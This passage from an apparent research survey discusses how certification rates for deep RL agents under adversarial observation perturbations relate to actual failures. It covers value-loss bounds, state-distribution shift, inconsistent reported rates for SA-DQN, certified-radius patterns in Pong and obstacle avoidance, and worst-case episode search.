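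Even the share of fully certified episodes only gives an upper limit on how often an adversary can interfere. Whether that interference does harm depends on the environment.

Imagine an agent that drives for 1,000 steps in each episode. At 999 of them the road is straight and the state is certified, so the certification rate is 0.999. At the other step the car reaches a level crossing with a train coming, and a small error in the image would make the agent drive on instead of stopping. The agent never crashes when undisturbed, but an adversary that disturbs only the image at the crossing makes it crash in every episode.

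A second agent drives along a road with two empty lanes that lead to the same place. It takes the left lane when a sensor reading is above 0.50 and the right lane otherwise. The reading is always 0.51, and the adversary can shift it by 0.05. The adversary can therefore control every action, so no state is certified and the rate is 0, yet no episode fails or loses any reward. Ranking the two agents by certification rate would put them in the wrong order.

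Two agents with the same rate can differ just as much. Suppose an agent never fails when undisturbed, but every clean episode includes at least one state where some error within the budget would change its action. Suppose also that it runs in two environments. In the first, a changed action has no effect, so the next state is the same as in the clean run. In the second, any departure from the clean action causes a crash. The clean trajectories, certificates and rate are identical in both environments, but under attack the agent fails in 0% of episodes in the first and 100% in the second.

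The construction works because a certification rate does not depend on what the environment would do after a different action, so no formula based on these certificates alone can improve on the coupling bound. Any improvement has to use information about the consequences of actions, and real tasks have plenty of it. Kumar and colleagues point out that in Pong, the agent's actions matter much more when the ball is close to the paddle and approaching it than when it is far away or moving off. They therefore certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change.

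### A bound on lost value

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of a different kind, their Theorem 5. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s without disturbance, and Ṽ(s) the same quantity under the strongest adversary within the budget. Then

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

Here ŝ is any observation within the budget of s, and R_max is the largest absolute reward in a single step. D_TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's action probabilities at s and at ŝ. If an agent brakes with probability 0.7 at s and 0.6 at ŝ, and otherwise does nothing, the distance is 0.1. For a deep Q-network, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes.

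The right-hand side depends on the worst state, even if the agent never visits it. The bound is the same whether the agent's action can be changed in one state out of a million or in all of them, so the certification rate does not affect the bound unless it is 1 over the entire state space.

The constant α is also very large. With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802 times R_max. But the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + … is only 100, so every value lies between −100 and +100 times R_max, and no two values can differ by more than 200 times R_max. Once a deep Q-network has a single changeable action, the theorem's bound on the loss is therefore 99 times the largest possible loss. For agents that choose randomly among actions, the bound is informative at this discount factor only if the distance is below about 0.01 at every state. With γ = 0.9, α is 182 times R_max and the largest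 possible difference is 20 times R_max. α is never smaller than the largest possible difference at any discount factor.

In the three-state environment of Zhang and colleagues, the theorem's bound can be exact or very loose. The policy that is best without an adversary earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 100. The adversary can present any state as any other, so it can make the agent choose wrongly everywhere and earn nothing. The true loss is then 100, but the bound is 19,802. A policy that tosses a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. Its distance is 0, so the theorem correctly gives a loss of 0.

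The reliance on the worst state is not essential to the proof. An attack in effect replaces the policy π by another, which takes the action π(ν(s)) in state s. Zhang and colleagues then use a theorem from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which limits the difference in return between any two policies. That theorem contains the average distance over the states that the first policy visits, with a weight of γ^t for the state at step t. Zhang and colleagues replace this average by the maximum, and they also leave out a division by 1 − γ in one of the terms. Undoing both changes gives, for a deep Q-network,

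loss of value ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · (1 − p_γ),

where p_γ is the certification rate with the same weights γ^t. The constant at γ = 0.99 is now 20,000 instead of 19,802, but a factor that can be very small multiplies it.

The coupling argument gives the same formula: the bound is the range of values times the episode length times the uncertified share. Values can differ by at most 200 R_max, and discounting at 0.99 gives an effective episode length of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, so the bound is 20,000 R_max times the uncertified share. It becomes informative when p_γ exceeds 0.99, and at 0.999 it limits the loss to 20 R_max, a tenth of the possible range.

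Zhang and colleagues wanted their theorem mainly to justify a training penalty, and its looseness doesn't undermine that use. In training, they replace the maximum over all states with a sum over sampled states. Achiam and colleagues' theorem supports this sum more directly because it uses an average instead of a maximum.

Even the averaged version does not fully guarantee against episode failure, because discounting gives late events almost no weight. At γ = 0.99, the state at step 1,000 has about 0.00004 times the weight of the first. If the level crossing came at the end of the drive, the adversary could cause a crash in every episode while lowering the agent's value at the start by less than 1% of R_max.

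## How the rate depends on the states the agent visits

A certification rate is a weighted average, and the undisturbed agent's own behaviour sets the weights. Let d(s) be the share of its steps that the agent spends in state s (its state distribution), and let c(s) be 1 if s is certified and 0 otherwise. Then

rate = Σ d(s) · c(s),

summed over all states. An attack cannot change c, which depends only on the network, the budget and the method of proof, but it can change d.

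### A car on the road and on the verge

Suppose a self-driving car is certified at every state on the road but at only 20% of the states on the grass verge. It drives on the road for 990 steps, then a gust of wind pushes it onto the verge, and it takes ten steps to steer back. It therefore spends 1% of its time on the verge, and its certification rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992.

An adversary cannot steer this car off the road because every action there is certified. But once the wind has pushed the car onto the verge, the adversary can change the action in four out of five states and turn the car away from the road more often than the car turns back. If each visit to the verge then lasts 990 steps instead of ten, the car spends half its time there. The share of visited states that are certified falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, although no certificate has changed. An adversary that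 could keep the car in the uncertified parts of the verge would lower the share to 0.50.

The clean rate also contains little information about the verge. Ten episodes of 500 steps would include about five visits to the verge, or 50 of the 5,000 states. If the car were certified at 60% of verge states instead of 20%, its clean rate would rise only from 0.992 to 0.996, but its rate when it spends half its time on the verge would rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

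### The weights that determine lost value

A result known as the performance-difference lemma shows which weights matter for the reward. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies. Here the first is the undisturbed policy π, and the second is the attacked policy, which takes the action π(ν(s)) in state s. If V and Ṽ again stand for the expected discounted reward without and with the attack, then

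V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · (the average of g(s) over the states visited under attack),

where g(s) = Q_π(s, π(s)) − Q_π(s, π(ν(s))).

Q_π(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the undisturbed policy afterwards, so g(s) is the value the agent loses from one changed action. The average weights the state at step t in proportion to γ^t.

To see why this holds, suppose an adversary attacks for the first k steps and then stops. With k = 0, the agent's expected reward is V(s₀), and as k grows, it approaches Ṽ(s₀). Going from k to k + 1 changes only the action the agent takes in s_k, the state it has reached under attack. It takes π(ν(s_k)) instead of π(s_k) and then continues undisturbed, which lowers its expected reward by γ^k · g(s_k) on average. Adding these reductions over all k gives the total loss, which is 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of g because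 the weights γ^k sum to 1/(1 − γ). *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives the algebra and a version for fixed-length episodes without discounting, in which the loss is the sum of the average g at each of the H steps.

At a certified state, the attack does not change the action, so g is zero and the state adds nothing to the loss. An uncertified state adds an amount that depends on how often the attacked agent visits it and how much value the changed action loses, which can be zero or negative. The certification rate instead weights each state by how often the agent visits it without an attack, and counts every uncertified state as 1 regardless of how much value is lost there.

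In the verge example, suppose that γ is 0.99 and that each changed action loses half a point. If the attacked car is on the verge half the time, the loss is 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 points. Using the unattacked car's 1% of time on the verge instead gives 100 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, which is 50 times too low.

Kakade and Langford call this kind of discrepancy a "measure mismatch". They studied it in training, where a policy can look nearly optimal on the states it visits and still be far from optimal on the states that a better policy would visit. They bound the error using the largest ratio between the two state distributions, and the same method works for attacks. If g(s) is the largest loss that any error within the budget can cause in state s, the total loss is at most the loss calculated from clean visits times the largest ratio of attacked to clean visits. For the car, the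 ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the bound of 20 points is exact. If the attacked agent reaches a state that the clean agent never visits, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

The gap between the network's own estimates of the action values is a natural substitute for g, but those estimates can be biased. Oikarinen and colleagues found that an agent trained by Zhang and colleagues' method consistently overestimated its values during a game of Freeway. They attribute this to the training loss, which requires a fixed margin between the values of the best action and the others even where the true difference is smaller, so the network learns to exaggerate the difference.

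### Rates away from the clean trajectory

Evaluators normally compute the certification rate on clean states, which the agent visits when no adversary is active. *SA DQN*, the code that Zhang and colleagues released, computes the rate in the same run as the undisturbed score. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) also collects its states by running the policy without an adversary. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) is less clear. It defines the rate as the percentage of frames where the best action is guaranteed to stay the same "during rollouts under attacks", which could mean that an adversary is active while the evaluator collects the states, or only that the guarantee holds against attacks.

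There seems to be no published rate that clearly comes from attacked trajectories. The closest work is *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), in which the agent computes bounds while it runs, using the disturbed observations it receives. These bounds apply on the attacked trajectory, but the agent uses them to choose its action, taking the one with the highest lower bound on its value. In later work, Everett and colleagues describe the resulting certificate as concerning the quality of the chosen action, not whether an error could change that action.

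An evaluator could measure an attacked rate with existing tools by running an attack and attempting the usual proof at each true state the agent visits. The proofs would take no longer than on clean states. But the rate would depend on the attack, and would stay near 0.992 if the adversary failed to keep the car on the verge. An attacked rate therefore lacks one of the main advantages of certification, which is independence from the attacker's skill.

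Kakade and Langford's remedy in training is to start the agent from a wide range of states, including ones it would rarely reach by itself. An evaluator could likewise start some episodes on the verge. The overall rate would then depend on an arbitrary mix of starts, but the evaluator could avoid choosing a mix by publishing separate rates for the road and the verge.

### Choices that move the number

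Even on clean trajectories, several choices in the evaluation change the weights.

One choice is whether to pool steps or average episodes. For the two highway episodes described earlier, pooling gave 0.85 and averaging gave 0.70. The 2023 paper pools, since it divides by the number of collected states, whereas Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a rate for each episode. Pooling and averaging give the same rate if all episodes have the same length.

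Early termination can make a worse agent look more stable. In a hypothetical example, two highway agents are certified at every state in the first ten steps, while traffic is light, and at half the states after that. The first agent completes its 30 steps and has a rate of (10 + 10)/30 = 0.67. The second always crashes at step ten, so only the states in light traffic are counted and its rate is 1.

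Freeway has the opposite problem, because the game continues after a collision. *An Oracle and Observations for the OpenAI Gym / ALE Freeway Environment* (Plank, Schuman and Patton, 2021) describes the rules. The player is a chicken that crosses ten lanes of traffic and earns a point each time it reaches the top. A car that hits the chicken knocks it down a lane or two. The chicken does not respond to input for a time after each collision and each successful crossing. An evaluator who counts every step therefore includes steps when no action has any effect. In the performance-difference lemma, those steps have a g of zero whether or not they are certified.

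The horizon affects the rate when early states differ from later ones. A game of Freeway lasts about two minutes and fifteen seconds, or roughly 2,000 decisions if the agent acts on every fourth frame. A limit of 500 steps, which Wu and colleagues use for their Atari games, would cover only the first quarter of the game. All ten cars begin every game at the same horizontal position, so the traffic in the opening steps is in an arrangement that may be rare later.

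Start states affect how much an evaluator learns from additional episodes. Plank and colleagues found that the traffic in Freeway looks very similar from game to game, although small differences in the cars' positions can matter a lot to the player. If an agent sees nearly the same traffic each time, 50 games contain much less information than 50 independent ones, and the statistical limits in the previous section, which assume independence, are too optimistic. For more variety, Plank and colleagues generated 10,000 single crossings starting at random moments in games with different random seeds. Certification runs could also start at such moments.

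Frame skipping usually has little effect on the rate, but it reduces the number of decisions. Suppose that in each 120-frame rally of Pong, the agent is uncertified for 12 frames while the ball approaches. An agent that acts on every frame has 12 uncertified decisions out of 120, and one that acts on every fourth frame has three out of 30. Both rates are 0.9, but the adversary has 12 opportunities in the first case and three in the second, where each decision controls the paddle for four frames. Oikarinen and colleagues' agents act on every fourth frame, while *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which established Atari games as a test for learning agents, used every fifth.

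### Training changes the distribution too

Trained agents visit different states, so one can have a higher certification rate than another that is at least as stable in every state. For example, a second car could be certified at more of the verge than the car in the earlier example, yet have a lower rate because it spends more time there.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states on the road | 100% | 100% |
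| Certified states on the verge | 20% | 40% |
| Clean time on the verge | 1% | 5% |
| Certification rate | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| Rate on a common set, half road and half verge | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training for robustness can change which states an agent visits. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for each sampled state at which another action might overtake the best one. Training can reduce this penalty by making the network more stable at difficult states, or by making it choose the same action almost everywhere. The second changes the policy and therefore the states the agent visits.

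Freeway is the clearest example, because a player can do fairly well there without looking at the screen. Plank and colleagues ran an agent that moves up at every step through 1,000 games with different random seeds. It scored 21 in 779 games, 23 in 204 and 24 in 17, averaging 21.46. Bellemare and colleagues report 21.0 for an agent that repeats one action, 22.5 for a slightly perturbed version of it, and 0 for an agent that acts at random. Plank and colleagues also searched for the best possible play in 25 games and reached 34 each time.

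| Freeway agent | Clean score | Certification rate at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 34.0 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN (Zhang and colleagues' method, trained with bounds) | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| RADIAL-DQN, first variant (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 21.75 | 1.000 |
| Always up | 21.46 | 1 at any budget, by definition |

The first RADIAL variant minimises an upper bound on the ordinary training loss under any error within the budget, whereas the variant described earlier penalises overlap between actions. The agent trained with the first variant scores within 0.3 points of one that always moves up, and its score stayed at exactly 21.75 when Oikarinen and colleagues attacked it with budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. These results are consistent with an agent that ignores the traffic, but confirming that would require a record of its actions.

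SA-DQN, by contrast, scored 30 in every one of its 50 games, well above what constant upward movement achieves, so it must respond to the traffic to some extent. Its score is still four points, or 12%, below the standard agent's. Some of that loss may come from being stable at difficult states, and some from avoiding them. The rate and the score are not enough to separate these effects, but an evaluator could do so by attempting proofs for SA-DQN at the states the standard agent visits.

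Oikarinen and colleagues saw similar collapses in other games. Their better variant normally requires a margin of half the difference in value between two actions. When they raised this to three quarters, the agent's clean score fell from 1,349.5 to 896 in BankHeist and from 44,495 to 4,870 in RoadRunner, and attacks no longer changed the score. They think the requirement was too strict and the policy collapsed into a simpler one. The simpler policy probably did not just repeat a single action, since Bellemare and colleagues' constant agent, which does, scored 0 in BankHeist and 900 in RoadRunner.

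A collapsed agent's certificates are still valid, but even a fully certified game guarantees the first RADIAL variant a score of only about 22 out of a possible 34. A certification rate of 1.000 should therefore be reported with the agent's clean score.

### Three rates for SA-DQN in RoadRunner

Different researchers report very different certification rates for SA-DQN on RoadRunner. Zhang and colleagues report 0.475, and Oikarinen and colleagues report 0.602 at the same budget. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports 0.819. The clean scores are much closer together, at 44,638, 45,870 and 46,372.

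The researchers may have measured different networks. Zhang and colleagues released their trained agents, so others could have tested the originals. But the 2024 paper on Q-learning, which introduces the same CAR-DQN training method as the 2025 paper, retrained all the agents it compared for 4.5 million steps, starting from Zhang and colleagues' standard model. If the 2025 figure comes from an agent retrained this way, it describes a different network from the one Zhang and colleagues released.

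The proof methods may also differ. Zhang and colleagues' software supports several besides the mixed scheme they used, and any of these could certify a different set of states for the same network.

Third, the states may differ because of the starting conditions, the length of the episodes, or the choice between pooling and averaging. Chance could also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues used 50 episodes and Oikarinen and colleagues used 20. If the rates of single episodes had a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap between 0.475 and 0.602 would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance alone. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it would be only 1.2 standard errors. None of the three papers reports how much the rate varies between episodes, and the published figures do not show which of these causes explain the gap.

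The problem also occurs in Freeway. The version of SA-DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained against simulated attacks has a rate of 0.0 there in their paper but 0.250 in the 2025 paper. Its scores in the two papers differ by at most 0.3 points, with or without an attack. The version trained with bounds has a Freeway rate of 1.000 in all three papers.

These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. In the 2025 paper, SA-DQN has a higher RoadRunner rate (0.819) than CAR-DQN (0.760), but CAR-DQN would rank higher with either of the two earlier figures for SA-DQN. A fair comparison would apply the same proof method to both networks, with the same starts, horizon and averaging method.

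## Step-by-step measurements: where uncertified states lie

A certification rate does not record the order of the steps, so it cannot show whether an agent's uncertified states come just before something goes wrong or when little is happening. A plot of the certified radius against time keeps that order. Wu and colleagues published such plots for six Pong agents, each trained by a different method, averaging the radius at each of 500 steps over ten episodes.

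### Two rallies of Pong

The radius rises and falls rhythmically for all six agents. To explain this, Wu and colleagues compared the radius with the screen images from frames 320 to 480, which contain two rallies. The agent won both, raising its score from two to four, and the radius followed almost the same course each time.

| Stage of the rally | Certified radius | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
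| The ball flies towards the opponent | Low | The agent has no critical move to make |
| The opponent hits it back | Rises gradually | The agent's moves prepare for the return |
| The ball approaches, and the agent hits it | Rises steeply | Every move affects whether the agent reaches the ball |
| The opponent misses, and the ball disappears | Collapses | Nothing on the screen calls for a particular action |

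If the budget lies between the lowest and highest radius, the agent is uncertified mainly when the ball is far away or gone, and certified when it has to hit the ball. Uncertified states would then cluster where a changed action does least harm, rather than at hazards. Wu and colleagues suggest that new training methods could focus on the more vulnerable states, but in Pong those would be states where the action hardly matters.

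This is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from one game and two rallies that ended well, so the close-up contains no failure that an uncertified state could have preceded. Wu and colleagues plotted the radii without listing them and ran no statistical test. The ten episodes were probably close to copies of one another, so they add less evidence than ten independent games would. Averaging would have blurred the rhythm if the rallies had come at different times in different episodes, but the rhythm is clearly visible and the spread between episodes is small. The agreement among six differently trained agents is better evidence, because it suggests that the rhythm comes from the game rather than from one network.

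### Why the radius follows the action gap

The radius grows with the gap between the averaged values of the two best actions. Near the middle of the range of values, the formula for the radius reduces to approximately

r ≈ 1.25 · σ · gap / (V_max − V_min),

so doubling the gap doubles the radius. Bound propagation depends on the gap in a similar way. It certifies a state when the gap there is larger than the most that the bounds allow it to shrink.

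In Pong, the gap depends on how much time the agent has to correct a mistake. Suppose the paddle is three moves away from where it has to be. If the ball arrives in ten steps, one wrong move leaves the agent nine steps to make four moves. The agent still reaches the ball, so the gap is close to zero. If the ball arrives in three steps, the same mistake leaves two steps to make four moves, and the agent loses the point.

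The gap may not explain the whole curve. Wu and colleagues describe the radius as climbing while the agent returns the ball and collapsing only when the opponent misses. But once the agent has hit the ball, its next few moves matter little, so the gap should already have fallen. The radius may stay high because it also depends on how good the agent's position is. Rescaled values of 0.525 and 0.475 give a radius of 0.063σ, while 0.95 and 0.90, which are equally far apart, give 0.182σ. An agent that has just played a winning shot has high value estimates, so its radius could stay large while the gap shrinks.

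*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the gap also depends on the time between decisions and shrinks in proportion to it. An agent retrained to act on every frame instead of every fourth would therefore have gaps and radii about a quarter as large. The earlier Pong example, in which frame skipping left the certification rate unchanged, holds only if the same moments stay certified. Each changed action would do about a quarter as much harm, but the adversary could change four times as many actions.

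### An obstacle straight ahead

A vehicle heading directly for an obstacle shows the opposite pattern. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a deep Q-network to steer a simulated vehicle past an obstacle to a target behind it. The vehicle moves forward at constant speed, and the agent chooses among five sideways speeds from −1 to 1. The reward is symmetric about the line y = 0, so passing on the left is as good as passing on the right. Roughly speaking, the trained agent steers left when y is positive and right when y is negative.

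The researchers then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measurement of y. The vehicle cleared the block from starts at y = 0.15 and y = −0.15, but crashed from y = 0. At 0.15, the noisy reading stays between 0.05 and 0.25, so the agent still steers left. Near zero, the reading can fall on the wrong side of the line. When the vehicle drifts left, a false reading can send it back to the right, and this alternation carries it straight into the block. De Priester and colleagues note that arbitrarily small noise can cause such crashes. With a budget of 0.1, the agent would have no certificate when y is between about −0.1 and 0.1, the region where it risks crashing.

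While the block is still far away, one wrong turn does almost no harm, because the vehicle can pass on the other side instead. The action gap between left and right is therefore close to zero, and the harm comes from repeated wrong turns. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that an action gap measures the loss from departing from the best action just once. In the performance-difference lemma, nearly all of the total loss comes from the last changes of direction, when the vehicle no longer has room to switch sides.

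By then the gap can be large, but the radius is still small. Suppose a successful pass is worth 1 and a crash 0, and the vehicle is so close that only a left turn avoids a crash when y is positive and only a right turn when y is negative. The gap is then 1 everywhere except on the line y = 0. But smoothing averages over readings on both sides of the line. The averaged values of left and right are Φ(y/σ) and Φ(−y/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the radius equals the distance to the line. At y = 0.02, the state has the largest possible gap but a radius of only 0.02. In Pong, the best move usually stays the same when the ball is slightly misplaced, so a state with a large gap also has a large radius.

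*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* analyses states from which a small observation error can lead to a state with a different best action, and describes them as sparse. Ties between best actions are central to the analysis. But even a few of these states can be dangerous if the agent has to drive through them when approaching an obstacle.

De Priester and colleagues propose training two policies whose regions overlap around the critical line. The vehicle keeps its current policy until it leaves that policy's region, so noise within the designed limit cannot make it switch back and forth. Certifying each policy separately would probably give more certificates near the line, since neither policy has to choose between left and right there. But the agent must now remember which policy it is using, so the proof for fully certified episodes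 no longer applies directly.

### Which hazards should have certificates

These mechanisms suggest different patterns for different hazards. Apart from the Pong curve and the head-on crash, the expectations below are untested.

| Situation | Example | Expected certificates |
|---|---|---|
| One action is clearly right, and small errors do not change which one | A ball close to the paddle | Strong |
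| Two opposite escapes are equally good | An obstacle straight ahead | Weak, and repeated errors can cause a crash |
| The right action depends on a faint cue | A distant train at a level crossing | Weak, and a single error can cause a crash |
| The network misjudges the danger | Traffic unlike any in training | Unrelated to the danger |
| Failure is already unavoidable | A car too close to stop or swerve | Weak, but the agent has nothing left to lose |

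Unavoidable failures could mislead an evaluator who looks only at the steps before each crash. If the car can no longer stop or swerve, all its actions have similar values, so certificates are likely to fail. Uncertified states would then cluster just before crashes, even though no certificate at those steps could have prevented the crashes.

### Other step-by-step data

Wu and colleagues also plotted the radius over time for nine agents in Highway and in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They used these plots to compare training methods and did not relate the radius to crashes or falls. CartPole should resemble Pong, because either push works while the pole is upright, and one becomes clearly right as it tips. The Highway plots are less suitable for finding hazards because they average ten episodes at each step, and a car that is boxed in at step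 12 of one episode may have an open road at step 12 of another.

Much of the same research team made the opposite assumption about Pong in *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which certifies agents against a different threat, an adversary who alters part of the training data. They split the recorded episodes into, for example, 50 parts, train a separate policy on each, and let the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing an episode can change at most one policy, so the winning action is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of episodes added or removed. They argue that "bottleneck states", such as those where the ball is about to reach the paddle, have smaller leads and therefore weaker certificates.

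*COPA* does not test this claim. It describes bottleneck states as ones where the policies disagree, so the chosen action has a small lead in those states by definition. The experiments cover Freeway, Breakout and Highway but not Pong, and the published distributions and averages do not show which steps had weak certificates. With 50 standard DQN policies voting on each state separately, the chosen action could withstand an average of 16.8 changes to the training data in Freeway, 7.2 in Highway and 2.1 in Breakout. *COPA* suggests that Freeway has few bottleneck states because the traffic is similar everywhere on the road.

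Both accounts of Pong could be right, because a vote measures whether separately trained policies agree, while the radius measures how large an error one policy can tolerate. The policies might disagree about a difficult return even if each has a large action gap. They might also disagree when the ball is far away, because almost any move is good enough then.

### Critical states and recorded failures

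Other research looks for critical states, where the choice of action matters most, without computing certificates. In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) find them by measuring how much Q-values vary across actions. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) reports that action values were a more reliable guide than the randomness of the policy's choices. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rates criticality from 0 to 1 and illustrates the idea with a driving teacher who warns a student about an obstacle without saying what to do.

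A critical state in this sense can still have a weak certificate, because the certificate depends on the gap between the best action and the second best. In the earlier highway example, the state is critical because moving into an occupied lane is far worse than doing nothing. But the radius is tiny because slowing down is almost as good as doing nothing. The driving teacher's warning is similar, since braking and swerving may both be fine and only driving on is disastrous.

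*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) has the closest data on actual failures. It defines the true criticality of a moment as the average reward lost when random actions replace the agent's own for n steps, and estimates it by replaying the game many times from that moment. The safety margin, calculated from these estimates, is the number of random actions the agent can take before it is likely to lose more than a chosen amount of reward. Replaying is too slow to do while the agent is running, so the paper predicts the margin from the difference between the network's outputs for the best and worst actions.

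In 100 episodes of the Atari shooting game Beamrider, they compared the margins shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed with the average over all steps. They tested two agents: APE-X, which chooses actions by their Q-values, and A3C, which learns action probabilities. The average margins below are for a tolerated loss of 0.5.

| Agent | 1 step before destruction | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | All steps |
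|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |

APE-X's margin was below average only in the last two of these measurements before destruction, while A3C's was low in all three. Just before destruction, the difference between the best and worst actions was in the top 5% of all steps in 22% of cases for APE-X and 47% for A3C. If the difference were unrelated to destruction, both figures would be about 5%.

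If the gap to the second-best action was also large at those moments, these results fit the Pong pattern, and many ships were lost at states that are relatively easy to certify. Nothing disturbed the observations, so the agents lost through their own choices, and certificates would only have guaranteed the same choices. But Grushin and colleagues computed no certificates, and 78% of APE-X's losses came outside the highest 5%.

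The network's outputs can also fail to reflect danger. In Pong, Grushin and colleagues' A3C network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations, even though the agent won by more than 20 points on average. They did not repeat the Beamrider comparison there because their agents rarely lost a point.

### Maps from formal verification

Researchers in formal verification have mapped where agents break stated safety rules. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) defines a violation rate as the share of possible inputs, measured by area, for which the agent breaks a rule. The paper notes that this rate differs from the probability of a violation in normal use, because the agent may rarely or never receive many of those inputs.

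*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) plots the states that can cause violations for a surgical robot next to the states the robot reached in 1,000 ordinary episodes. Its safety-trained agent had a violation rate of 3.07%, compared with 27% for the unsafe version. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) samples only regions around unsafe states, so its violation counts cannot be compared with counts elsewhere.

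*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closest to mapping uncertified states. It divides the input space into small regions and displays the adversarial inputs alongside the layout of the environment. A map like this could reveal a cluster near a wall, but showing that uncertified states are more common there would also require weighting each region by how often the agent visits it.

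No published study seems to have tested directly whether uncertified states cluster near hazards. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) breaks the certified radius of a whole trajectory into radii for single steps, but uses them to train agents, not to study where certification fails. Li and colleagues' 2026 bounds apply to the total reward and do not show at which steps certificates fail.

### How to test for clustering

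A sound test would compare certification with the number of steps left before a failure, using undisturbed episodes of a task such as Highway. Attacked episodes would bias the result, because every failure an adversary causes comes after at least one uncertified state.

The evaluator should compare states within the same episode, because heavy traffic may both raise the risk of a crash and leave more states uncertified throughout an episode. For each crash, the evaluator could take the state five steps earlier and a random state from before that, and attempt a proof at both. The evaluator should use the simulator to identify and leave out crashes that no sequence of actions could still have avoided. The state near the crash always comes later in the episode than the random one, so the evaluator should also compare early and late states in episodes without a crash, to see how much of any difference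 is due to time alone.

A second analysis would hold the action gap fixed, for example by comparing states from the same episode with similar gaps between the best and second-best actions. A regression over all steps can do this with the formula

log-odds of being uncertified = episode effect + β · (near a failure) + f(gap),

where f is a flexible curve fitted to the data. Without the gap term, β shows whether uncertified states cluster near failures at all. With it, β shows whether certificates fail there more often than the gap alone would explain, perhaps because the network is unusually sensitive. In Pong, β would probably be negative without the gap term and closer to zero with it.

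Suppose 20% of states near a crash are uncertified, compared with 10% of the others. If the two states in each pair are otherwise independent, an evaluator needs about 200 crashes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agent that crashes in 2% of its episodes would have to drive about 10,000 episodes, or up to 300,000 steps. With bound propagation, the agent runs at its normal speed and the evaluator needs only 400 proofs, two per crash. A smoothed agent that takes two to nine seconds per step would need a week to a month of computing time.

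## Worst-case calculations over whole episodes

An evaluator with a simulator can test which uncertified states are dangerous. At each uncertified state, the evaluator works out which actions an adversary might cause, tries them all, and follows every resulting episode to its end. The lowest total reward among these episodes is a guaranteed minimum for that starting state. This method is difficult to use because there can be too many episodes to simulate.

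### How uncertified states become branches

Only one action is possible at a certified state, so the path of an episode splits only at uncertified states, into one branch for each action that the proof fails to rule out. If every path passes through n uncertified states with m possible actions at each, there are m^n sequences of actions.

| Steps | Certification rate | Uncertified states per path | Sequences with 2 possible actions | Sequences with 3 possible actions |
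|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 50 | about 10^15 | about 10^24 |
| 200 | 0.475 | 105 | about 10^32 | about 10^50 |

The table assumes that every path has the same rate as the clean one. This may be far from true, so a high clean rate does not guarantee a small search. The self-driving car in the earlier example has a clean rate of 0.992 but lacks a certificate at 80% of states on the verge. A branch that spends 100 steps on the verge passes through 80 uncertified states. Even with only two possible actions at each, that makes about 10^24 sequences to search.

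Branches can also merge. In Freeway, moving up and then waiting leaves the chicken at the same height as waiting and then moving up. If the traffic moves the same way whatever the chicken does, and we ignore the delays after collisions, the state after t steps depends only on the chicken's height. With three actions (up, down and wait), at most 2t + 1 heights are possible, so the first 80 steps contain at most 6,400 different states. There are 3^80, or about 10^38, action sequences, but a search that stores each state and the lowest score with which it was reached can skip nearly all of them.

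### The absolute search and its greedy shortcut

Changing one early action can redirect a whole episode, so Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a full search. They call the result the absolute worst-case reward (AWC).

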